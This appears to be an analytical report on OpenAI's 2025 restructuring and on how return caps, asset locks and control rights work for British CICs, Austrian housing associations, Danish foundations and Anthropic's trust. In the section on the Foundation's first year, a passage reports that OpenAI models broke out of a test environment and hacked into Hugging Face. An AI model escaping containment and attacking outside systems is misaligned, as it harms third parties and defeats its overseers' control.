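Before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit was small on paper. Its claim on future surplus might have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gave the nonprofit no money to spend. According to Fortune (2026), the nonprofit reported expenses of $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit company took over most of the staff and work. The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for 2024 shows net assets of about $14 million.

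At the end of 2025 the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, presumably the warrant. If so, the warrant made up about a sixth of the total, which is a lot for a right that pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold.

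The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of those holdings. Nearly all of it was a single round of grants in December, when 208 community organisations across the United States received $40.5 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called this OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to date. The restructuring was only two months old at the time, so the low figure for 2025 is weak evidence of the Foundation's plans.

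The OpenAI Foundation's spending has grown since, though it remains small relative to its assets. The Foundation later added $9.5 million to the first round, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In October 2026 it announced another $50 million for 163 organisations that provide community services, arts and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

The larger promises concern science and safety. In March 2026 OpenAI said that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas such as curing diseases, the economic effects of AI and protection against its risks. The Foundation later wrote in a recruitment notice that it was well on its way to this goal, with a team that was "still small" and more than 20 jobs to fill. The $1 billion would be about 0.6% of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. The sum includes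 the first part of a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. OpenAI had set no timetable for that commitment when the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) appeared.

The law does not require the OpenAI Foundation to give its money away faster. The 5% payout rule for private foundations would require more than $8 billion a year on its holdings of $167 billion. But *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill, explains that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which is exempt from that rule. Its directors can therefore decide how much of the money reaches the public in any given year.

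The Foundation will probably have to sell part of its stake in OpenAI to spend the full $25 billion. OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends soon, since at the time of the restructuring it expected to use up $115 billion in cash through 2029. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint the company's directors after a sale, because that power comes from special rights rather than from the number of shares it owns.

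A public share offering would make selling easier. Mowshowitz described OpenAI in late 2025 as looking to list at $1 trillion, and Fortune reported in May 2026 that the verdict against Musk could clear the way for an offering. At $1 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. A listing would also make the end of the cap almost permanent. OpenAI's earlier investors had signed contracts that limited their returns, but people who buy shares on a stock exchange would be paying for unlimited returns, and a company that wanted to restore the cap would have to compensate them.

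## How return limits have fared outside AI

OpenAI's cap was a term in private contracts, and the company could drop it once its investors and its nonprofit agreed. Other limits on what owners may take out of a company are backed by a statute, a regulator or an outside foundation. Several have lasted for decades, although most of the companies they cover grow slowly or need little outside capital.

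### British community interest companies

The community interest company (CIC) is a British legal form, available since 2005, for businesses that trade for the good of a community, such as a café or a local bus service. There were 37,081 CICs by March 2025, according to the *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025). A CIC can borrow money, sign contracts and pay its directors like any other company, but it has an asset lock that its owners can never remove.

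Suppose a community interest company (CIC) runs buses and owns a depot worth £1 million. Under the government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, it may sell the depot to anyone for the full market price, because the asset lock then covers the £1 million in cash. It may give the depot to another organisation with an asset lock, such as a charity, if its articles name that organisation or if the CIC Regulator, a public official, consents. It may not sell the depot to a director's brother for £200,000. If the company closes with its debts paid, shareholders get back the capital they put in and any unpaid dividend, and the rest goes to another asset-locked organisation.

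The rules also block some less obvious ways around the limits. A CIC can't buy back shares for more than investors originally paid the company, so it can't disguise a large dividend as a buyback. Excessive pay for directors may breach the asset lock. A CIC also can't become an ordinary company. It can stop being a CIC only by dissolving or becoming a charity.

The limit on dividends is a separate rule that originally had two parts. A community interest company (CIC) could pay out at most 35% of its distributable profits, and the yearly dividend on a share could not exceed a set percentage of what the investor had paid for it. That percentage was the Bank of England's base rate plus five points until 2010, when the CIC Regulator raised it to a flat 20%. The government abolished the per-share limit from October 2014, leaving only the 35% rule.

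The table shows the effect on an investor who paid £100,000 for all of a CIC's shares, assuming a base rate of 4%.

| Rules in force | Largest dividend if profits are £30,000 | Largest dividend if profits are £1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2005 | £9,000 | £9,000 |
| From 2010 | £10,500 | £20,000 |
| Since October 2014 | £10,500 | £350,000 |

The changes hardly matter for the company with small profits. For the very successful one, the investor's maximum annual dividend rose from 9% of the investment to 350%. Britain abolished the rule that resembled a capped return, although that rule limited each year's dividend rather than the lifetime total. The remaining rule fixes how profits are split but puts no ceiling on the amount the investor can receive.

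The government had a reasonable complaint about the old rule, because a cap based on cash invested gives almost nothing to people who contributed work. A director with a single £1 share could receive at most 20p, whatever the profit, even if the share was now worth £100, as the House of Lords was told (Parallel Parliament, 2014). The CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013) gives the example of four founders with one share each, whose company makes a distributable profit of £2,858. Under the 35% rule alone, they can receive £250 each. With £1 shares, the old rule would have allowed them 20p each.

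The reasoning behind the change was weaker. Fewer than a quarter of CICs had chosen to have shares, and the CIC Regulator acknowledged that the 2010 increase in the cap had not raised the proportion. The Regulator took this as a sign that the cap was still too tight, but it could also have meant that the cap was not what put investors off. On the separate cap for loans whose interest depends on a company's performance, ten respondents to the consultation wanted to keep the limit of 10%, nine wanted to abolish it and eight wanted to raise it. The Regulator doubled it to 20%. Members of the Regulator's expert panel worried that looser caps might attract investors and entrepreneurs "for the wrong reasons".

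The looser rules did not bring an obvious surge of new companies. The number of CICs approved each year nearly doubled in the four years before the change, from 1,296 in 2009–10 to 2,494 in 2013–14, but rose by only 14% over the next four. Approvals grew rapidly later, reaching 8,376 in 2024–25. These totals are a poor measure of investment, though, because most CICs can't pay dividends to private investors. In November 2013, the dividend cap applied to only 1,107 of the 8,666 registered CICs.

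The asset lock on community interest companies (CICs), unlike the dividend cap, has stayed in place, but the companies often don't last. The Regulator's yearly figures add up to about 65,600 approvals and 28,000 dissolutions since 2005, while only a few hundred CICs converted to another legal form. So the lock has rarely been tested by a rich company whose owners badly wanted to break it.

It is also hard to tell how well anyone enforces it. In 2024–25 the CIC Regulator received 36 complaints, none of them about asset transfers, and opened no formal investigation. The office spent £380,212 that year, or about £10 for each registered CIC. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, found no formal investigations in earlier annual reports either. The current Regulator's main job is running Companies House, the general company register, and the government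 wants to merge it with the CIC Regulator's office.

The Fundraising Regulator, which is separate from the CIC Regulator, received 73 complaints about community interest companies (CICs) in the year to August 2025. The complaints were about fundraising, not secret payouts to owners, so they are not evidence that the asset lock is failing. They do support Preston's suspicion that the CIC Regulator receives few complaints because few people know it exists.

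### Austrian limited-profit housing

Austria applies a tighter limit on a much larger scale to its limited-profit housing associations, which own hundreds of thousands of rented homes. Under a 1979 law, the associations set rents to cover the costs of land, construction, finance and upkeep. Their owners may take only a limited yearly return on the capital they paid in, and the associations must put any further surplus back into housing.

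Suppose an owner put in €1 million and the permitted return is 4%. The owner can take up to €40,000 a year, whether the association's buildings are worth €20 million or €200 million. An owner who leaves gets back the capital they paid in, but no share of the value built up in the buildings. Austria has kept this rule, which is close to the one Britain abolished for community interest companies (CICs).

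One reason is probably that an association that broke the rules could lose its status, and with it an exemption from corporation tax on its main business and the public housing loans on which associations depend heavily. CICs have no comparable tax benefits. Austria also requires every association to belong to an auditing federation, which regularly examines its accounts, and provincial governments supervise the associations. Breaches are therefore more likely to be discovered than under a regulator that waits for complaints.

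Austria's limited-profit housing associations remain among the country's main developers of new homes despite the limit on their returns. Economists at the research institute WIFO found that private landlords charged lower rents where the associations held more of the housing stock. This fits the idea that cheap housing forces competitors to charge less, but the return limit is only part of the reason the associations' rents are low, since tax relief and subsidised loans also keep them down.

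Return limits suit housing unusually well. A finished block of flats brings in steady rent for decades, and lenders accept it as security. Housing associations can therefore borrow most of what they need and have little use for investors who want a large return for taking a large risk.

### Companies owned by foundations

Danish foundations control two of the country's best-known companies, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Each foundation owns well under half of its company's capital but holds about three quarters of the votes, because its shares carry extra votes. The foundations have no owners, and they spend their income on science, culture and other purposes, or invest it.

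Neither company caps what its other shareholders can earn. Someone who bought Novo Nordisk shares before its weight-loss drugs succeeded kept the whole gain. Foundation ownership is therefore evidence about charities keeping a large stake and control, as OpenAI's does now, but only indirect evidence about limiting investors' returns.

Even this arrangement has been loosened when a company needed capital. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter used to require it to own a majority of the brewer's capital. In 2007 the foundation changed the charter to require only a majority of the votes, which let Carlsberg issue new shares to help pay for a large takeover. The foundation kept control but gave up part of its claim on the company's profits. OpenAI's nonprofit made a similar choice in 2025.

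Supporters of foundation ownership often cite research by the Danish economist Steen Thomsen. A Green party motion in the German parliament, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2018 study he wrote with Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, as evidence that foundation-owned companies can be successful, innovative and resilient in a crisis. The study found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than companies with other kinds of ownership. An earlier study by Thomsen and Rose found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen were no less profitable than other companies listed there.

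These results count against the view that a company must perform badly without a private owner pushing for profit, but they don't show that foundation ownership causes long survival. Founders tend to give a foundation a business that has already succeeded. Comparing companies of the same age and size removes part of this problem, but a founder may know things about the company's prospects that its accounts don't show. Some of the longer survival also comes from the ownership structure itself, because many companies disappear when a competitor buys them, and nobody can buy a company whose foundation refuses to sell.

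### Steward-ownership and the veto share

A smaller company can get some of the same protection without being owned by a large foundation. In steward-ownership, the people who run a company hold the votes, but they can't take its profits or sell it for their own gain. A company can write these rules into its articles, but its owners can usually change them later. A veto share, sometimes called a golden share, lets its holder block such changes.

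Suppose a software company has 100 voting shares. Its managers and staff hold 99, which pay no dividends, and an outside foundation holds the last one. Under the company's articles, the foundation must consent to any sale of the company, any dividend on the voting shares and any change to these clauses. A competitor then offers €50 million, and the managers and staff all vote to accept. The foundation's statutes oblige it to refuse, so the sale fails.

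Under ordinary voting rules, the foundation would have lost by 99 to 1. Its power comes from the clause requiring its consent, which works only because it is also protected from amendment. The Berlin search engine Ecosia adopted a version of this arrangement in 2018, with the Purpose Foundation holding the veto.

The foundation can only refuse proposals, so it can't tell the managers what to build. In most years it has nothing to do, so it costs little to run. But if a rich company challenges it, a foundation with a few employees might have to fight a long lawsuit, or resist managers who say the company will collapse without the buyer's money. Beck and colleagues also describe the German versions as complex, expensive and legally uncertain, which is one of their arguments for a new kind of company.

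### Startup finance with a ceiling

Some investors agree to a limit from the start. In revenue-based finance, a company pays the investor a percentage of its revenue until the payments reach a fixed multiple of the investment. Suppose an investor provides €500,000 in return for 5% of revenue, up to a total of €1 million. If the company's revenue is €2 million a year, the payments reach the limit after ten years and the investor earns about 15% a year. If revenue is €10 million a year, they reach it after two years and the investor earns about 62% a year. The investor still gains from the company's success because the money arrives sooner.

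CICs may take similar loans, with a yearly limit instead of a total. In the CIC Regulator's example, a company borrowed £150,000, still owes £140,000, and pays interest equal to 25% of its turnover. On turnover of £50,000, it owes £12,500 in interest, just under the £14,000 limit then in force. Today's limit, 20% of the outstanding debt, would let it pay up to £28,000. The Regulator found little evidence that CICs were using such loans.

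A low cap on returns suits businesses that mostly survive, so it fits badly with venture capital. Suppose a fund puts €1 million into each of ten startups and can get back at most three times its money from any of them. If four reach the cap and the others fail, the fund collects €12 million. If only three do, it collects €9 million and loses money. Without a cap, the fund could have nine failures and still collect €50 million if the tenth company returned fifty times the investment.

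The American fund Indie.vc tried limiting its returns from 2015. Its later terms let founders buy back most of its stake out of revenue, for a total of three times what it had invested. But if a company raised ordinary venture capital or was sold, the fund could keep a normal equity stake, so the limit did not apply in many of the cases where it would have reduced the fund's returns most. Company founders were willing to use the model, but Indie.vc stopped making investments in 2021 because its own founder could not find enough large institutions willing to back a bigger version.

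### Germany's proposed company with locked assets

Germany's governing parties have promised a new legal form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV), or company with locked assets. The justice and finance ministries published an outline of it, *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (BMJV and BMF, 2026), on 4 March 2026, after more than six years of debate (Verfassungsblog, *Konzept und Rahmen*, 2026). The outline goes further than any of the limits above.

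A GmgV would have to keep all its profits. Members could not sell or inherit their membership. A member who paid in €1,000 would leave with at most €1,000, even if the company had become worth €10 million. The next person could therefore take over without being rich. The members would normally have one vote each, though a founder who brought in an existing business could have extra votes or a veto.

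Members could not later vote to undo the lock. The company could not convert into another German legal form, and it could move elsewhere in the European Union only by adopting a form with a comparable lock. If it closed, any assets left after paying creditors and departing members would go to another GmgV or to the state. Each company would have to join one of the auditing associations that already inspect German cooperatives.

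The ministries also want to ban indirect ways of taking out profits, so neither managers' bonuses nor investors' interest could be tied to the company's results. A GmgV could not offer a capped return like OpenAI's, because the investor's payment would still depend on profit.

Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum, the main group campaigning for the GmgV, thinks the ban on sharing profits with investors goes too far. Its *Stellungnahme zum Rahmenkonzept des BMJV zur Einführung einer „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“* says the ban would make the form unusable for many companies, especially startups and those in a crisis. The foundation proposes allowing investors a share of profits, limited in time or amount, as long as they have no votes. It argues that ordinary loans often put more short-term pressure on a company. A €5 million loan at 8% costs €400,000 a year even when the company is losing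 money, while a profit share costs nothing until the company makes a profit.

That is a good answer for a company that raises money once, but it is less convincing for one that needs a new funding round every year, because investors can influence its decisions by threatening not to invest. Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum accepts that investors may have this power, but replies that lenders, suppliers and employees have it too.

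Other critics dislike the lock itself. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) argue in *Rahmenkonzept des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2026) that the form is the wrong priority and would strengthen neither growth nor competitiveness. The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) warns in *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) that it would make financing harder, put capital to poor use and create dangers by lasting forever. Beck and colleagues object to the ministries' proposal to tax the company's accumulated wealth at regular intervals, in place of the inheritance tax that its members' heirs would never pay. They argue that nobody in a GmgV inherits anything, so there is no gain to tax.

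There is some demand for the GmgV. Beck and colleagues report that more than 1,000 companies called in 2024 for its quick introduction, and that 42% of 417 family businesses in a 2021 survey could imagine using it. This interest is untested, however, because no law yet provides for the form. In July 2026 the Greens asked the government to present a bill as soon as possible. *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), a press release from November, still describes the form as planned, based on the March outline. In October, Hausding's *Regierung plant Modernisierung des Genossenschaftsrechts* (2026) reported that the government had sent parliament a bill on cooperatives, but the government appears not to have introduced one for the GmgV by early December.

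### How an AI developer differs

| Arrangement | What it limits | Who can enforce it | Who can loosen it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British CIC | Dividends to 35% of profits, and transfers of assets | A regulator | Ministers and Parliament |
| Austrian housing association | Yearly return on owners' capital | Auditors and provincial governments | Parliament |
| Danish foundation ownership | Sale of control, but not shareholders' returns | The foundation's board and state authorities | The foundation's board, with official approval |
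| Veto share | Dividends on voting shares, and sale of the company | An outside foundation | The company, if that foundation agrees |
| OpenAI's cap, 2019 to 2025 | Each investor's total return | The nonprofit's board and state attorneys general | The company, its nonprofit and its investors |

The most obvious difference between these cases and AI is the amount of money. The loan in the CIC Regulator's example was £150,000, while OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a single round in 2024. Austrian associations raise large sums, but mostly as loans against buildings that will still be useful in fifty years. An AI developer's chips lose much of their value within a few years, and nobody can be sure that the model trained on them will pay for itself. The developer therefore needs investors who accept a high risk of loss, and Indie.vc's experience suggests that such investors, or the institutions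 behind them, resist low caps on their returns. A foundation controls Novo Nordisk, one of Europe's largest companies, but the company had about a century to grow and funded much of that growth from its own profits.

A cap on returns is also harder to defend when a company grows quickly, because investors would gain more by removing it and the people guarding it have little time to find money and expertise. Britain took more than five years, from the first consultation in 2009 to October 2014, to loosen and then abolish the limit on dividends per share, while OpenAI's value more than tripled in one year. An office with the CIC Regulator's budget could not have paid for the investment bank that Delaware hired to analyse OpenAI's restructuring.

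An asset lock would also be harder to apply to an AI developer. CICs may sell assets at their market price, which works for a bus depot because sales of similar depots show what it is worth. An unreleased AI model has no such price. If the developer sold it to an ordinary company for $10 billion and it later earned $500 billion, the lock would have protected only the $10 billion. A developer with an asset lock would also need someone who could forbid the sale, as the holder of a veto share can.

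The case for giving that power to someone with nothing to gain does apply to AI developers. Austrian owners can't vote themselves a higher return, and Ecosia's managers can't sell the company without the Purpose Foundation. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, by contrast, needed the agreement of Microsoft, whose returns were capped. A developer could also copy the German plan and rule out conversion into any legal form with a weaker lock. Such a rule would have made OpenAI's restructuring much harder, but American company law has no ready-made form that includes one.

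Austria's other advantage is that an association loses benefits if it breaks the rules. A government could do the same for AI by reserving cheap loans, public computing power or large contracts for developers that limit their investors' returns. But these benefits would have to be worth many billions of dollars a year to matter to a company of OpenAI's size. Without them, a developer that finds a limit too expensive can start out as an ordinary company, as anyone in Britain, Austria or Denmark is free to do.

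## Whether limiting profit changes who decides

OpenAI still capped investors' returns on 17 November 2023, when the board of its nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days the company had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. OpenAI has since dropped the cap but kept the nonprofit in control. Anthropic never had a cap, but it lets a trust with no financial stake choose most of its directors.

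### The board crisis of November 2023

Four of the board's six members decided to remove Altman: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors who held no shares, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The four had the legal right to remove him because the nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no votes on its board. In public they said little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

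More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed it too. Loyalty to Altman was one reason, and money was probably another. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and it had little reason to pay that price if the staff were leaving.

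The cap did not reduce this pressure. Suppose an engineer held shares worth $2 million, with a cap of $10 million on what she could ever collect. The cap limited her future gains, but she could still lose the whole $2 million that week.

Microsoft made the threat to leave believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman a new research group, and the company said it would match the pay of anyone who followed them. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, but it supplied the computing power and held a licence to the technology, so it could have continued much of the work itself.

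The directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days and then agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The old board won concessions that included keeping Altman and Brockman off the new board at first and Altman's acceptance of an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale completed the investigation in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board.

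The nonprofit could choose the chief executive, but it could not make 700 people work for that person, and Microsoft owned the computers. A cap on returns does not change either of these limits on the nonprofit's power.

The episode is weaker evidence about conflicts between safety and profit. According to the same summary, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they worried about product safety or the pace of development. They also gave the staff no warning and almost no reasons. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Employees might have reacted differently if they had heard that at the time, or had heard of a specific danger. A nonprofit board could perhaps win such a fight if it prepared its case and had another source of computing power.

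### The control terms of October 2025

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware focused on control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the most detailed public list of terms.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares, known as Class N, in the business, OpenAI Group. While it keeps them, only its board can appoint the business's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum describes only the power to appoint as "sole", so other shareholders might also be able to remove a director. The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that can vote on directors, except for some Class B shares.

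Nobody else can make the Foundation give up the Class N shares, and it would keep them even if it sold its whole financial stake.

The Foundation has less direct control over the chief executive than before. In 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman directly. The business now has its own board, so the Foundation would have to persuade those directors to act, or replace them first. Mowshowitz thought the control terms were reasonably good overall, but wanted the Foundation to have an explicit power to hire and fire the chief executive.

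The terms are strictest on safety. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally balance its purpose against shareholders' interests, but OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the business to reduce a risk, or halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board but may attend all its meetings.

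Suppose a model passes its tests, but the committee wants three more months of checks, which would cost $2 billion in lost sales. The directors are not allowed to count that loss against the delay. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Commercial pressure can therefore still influence the decision, even if no one mentions shareholders.

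Someone also has to decide which questions count as safety questions. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's founding documents do not define "safety and security decisions". Managers could move computing power from safety researchers to a new product and call it a budget decision, and the ordinary balancing rule would then apply.

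The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the mission of the business or any material weakening of the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes. Notice gives an official who objects time to go to court before the change takes effect, but it does not give the official a veto.

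These terms make it much harder for anyone to take legal control away from the nonprofit. They do less to prevent what defeated the board in 2023, because staff can still leave. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models through 2032, Transformer reports, so it could again offer them a place to continue their work. OpenAI has also filed initial papers for another share sale, this time a stock exchange listing, according to Bracy. If the committee halted an important release a month before the listing, employees would have even more to lose than in 2023.

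### The Foundation's first year in control

The Foundation and the business have nearly the same directors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, including Altman and two finance executives who joined in July 2026. The Foundation needs six votes to overrule the business. Even if both directors who serve only the Foundation agreed, at least four others would have to vote against a company they also direct.

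OpenAI says it chose overlapping boards "to avoid fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, because directors who see the business from the inside hear about problems sooner, and Toner complained that the board had not been told about ChatGPT. But the overlap also means most of the people checking a decision helped to make it. The memorandum's remedy is annual training for these directors on the duties they owe to each board.

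The agreement required the Foundation to have a second director of its own within a year. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano is a prominent AI safety researcher who once led a team at OpenAI that worked on making AI systems follow human intentions. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was made for public relations. The motive matters less than the fact that the Foundation has only two such directors. Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can ask hard questions and attend the other board's meetings without a vote, but they can't decide anything for the full Foundation board by themselves.

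OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the safety committee has halted any release. The committee may have been passive, or managers may have changed their plans before it had to intervene. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI is not obliged to publish the committee's decisions. The US government's delay of GPT-5.6 is the better-known case of someone outside management holding up an OpenAI model.

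The most serious known failure happened before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The accident fell within the committee's responsibilities because the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but a power to halt releases would not have prevented it.

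*OpenAI Report Card* blames weak preparation. It counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. It also cites doubts about whether a few part-time directors can do the committee's job, and claims the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund the committee properly. The memorandum contains no such requirement and sets no budget or staffing level, which looks like a gap in the agreement rather than a breach of it.

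The same critics object to directors' outside interests. They write that about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. The critics value Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Neither the old cap nor the new control terms would limit such gains, because the money comes from other companies. The memorandum requires conflict of interest policies, but the board of the business judges whether its own directors are independent.

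OpenAI has rejected the accusation that it neglects its charitable duties. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, written before the final terms existed, it said that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" (OpenAI, 2025). After the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, the company asked California's governor for stronger safety laws, including shutdown controls and independent audits. Such laws would also bind its competitors, but the request suggests that OpenAI doesn't consider oversight by an owner enough.

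Bracy and Aguilar report that California's attorney general confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in reply to their coalition's public records request. In September 2026 the same office said it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. Neither investigation appears to have produced a public result by early December. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has no nonprofit owner, so at least some public scrutiny doesn't depend on who owns a company.

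Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying it had never imposed its values on the business. That overlooks its attempt in November 2023, though the attempt's failure supports him. Mowshowitz thinks the new powers could matter more than the Foundation's share of the profits if its directors used them, but he also thinks Altman has in effect captured the board. There is no clear public example of the Foundation overruling the business in the first year, but a single year in which the two boards barely differed is a weak test of its powers.

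### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separated control from money without limiting what investors earn. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits but can elect four of the company's seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose their own successors. In October 2026 the trust had one vacant seat and four trustees: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

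The founders' power comes from a different share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock exchange listing, the seven founders jointly hold one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Those votes decide the other three board seats. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses once the group holding it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders.

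Those ordinary shareholders have very little influence, and the filing warns them that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. Large commercial partners have even less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the November listing, all in Class N shares. Anthropic's Class N shares carry no votes on general matters, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which confer control.

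Anthropic still expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it. Investors will evidently pay a great deal for shares that give them almost no say, as long as their returns are not capped. This fits OpenAI's experience in 2025, when investors accepted the nonprofit's control once the cap was gone. It also suggests that a developer can protect its mission from shareholders with less loss of investment by withholding votes than by capping profits, though the public then gets a much smaller share of the money.

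Suppliers can have power over a developer that ownership rules don't limit, as Microsoft demonstrated in 2023. Anthropic had roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and some suppliers' contracts set the conditions under which Anthropic can draw financing. Zinner found no evidence that any of them had used those rights to put pressure on the company. If one did, the trust's right to choose directors would do little to help.

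The trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that in early October only three of the six sitting directors were trust appointees, because one had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably would have had one on a motion to replace him, but a three-to-three vote would have failed anyway. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat. However, Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so if that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own.

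The trust also has little authority beyond elections. It receives advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives the directors it chose time to resist. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block major decisions under rules the company had not disclosed. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the listing documents deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees could not stop managers from releasing a risky model. They could only advise against it, rely on the directors they had chosen, or replace those directors.

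The rules for changing the trust are harder to establish. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which it called a "failsafe" for an untested design. Loops found no such override in the autumn 2026 charter and concluded it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the listing documents, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry no economic rights and vote only on limited matters.

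The people the trust is supposed to check may therefore be able to remove the check if they agree among themselves. OpenAI's Foundation is safer in this respect, because only its own board can give up the Class N shares. But nine of that board's 11 members also direct the business, while Anthropic's trustees are a separate group.

Anthropic's filing also covers what happens after the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. If the trust's share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, and the mission would depend on how well anyone can enforce them.

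### Who can enforce a public benefit duty

OpenAI describes a PBC as a company that is "required to advance its stated mission". Mowshowitz thinks this gets the law backwards, because in practice the form allows directors to consider wider interests but doesn't force them to. The wording of Delaware's statute is closer to OpenAI's view, since it requires directors to balance wider interests with those of shareholders, but the statute's enforcement rules support Mowshowitz's view.

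Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would cost $10 billion. A listing makes the threshold much lower. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, about 22,500 shares would have been enough, so a charity worried about AI safety could have bought the right to sue for about $2 million.

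A shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors did too little for the public would probably lose. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would approve the decision. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a report on a model's risks, discussed it for a day and released the model because they thought the benefits were greater. A judge who disagreed would still have to accept their choice. Most shareholders who can afford to sue also care about their returns, so they are more likely to complain that directors did too much for the public than too little.

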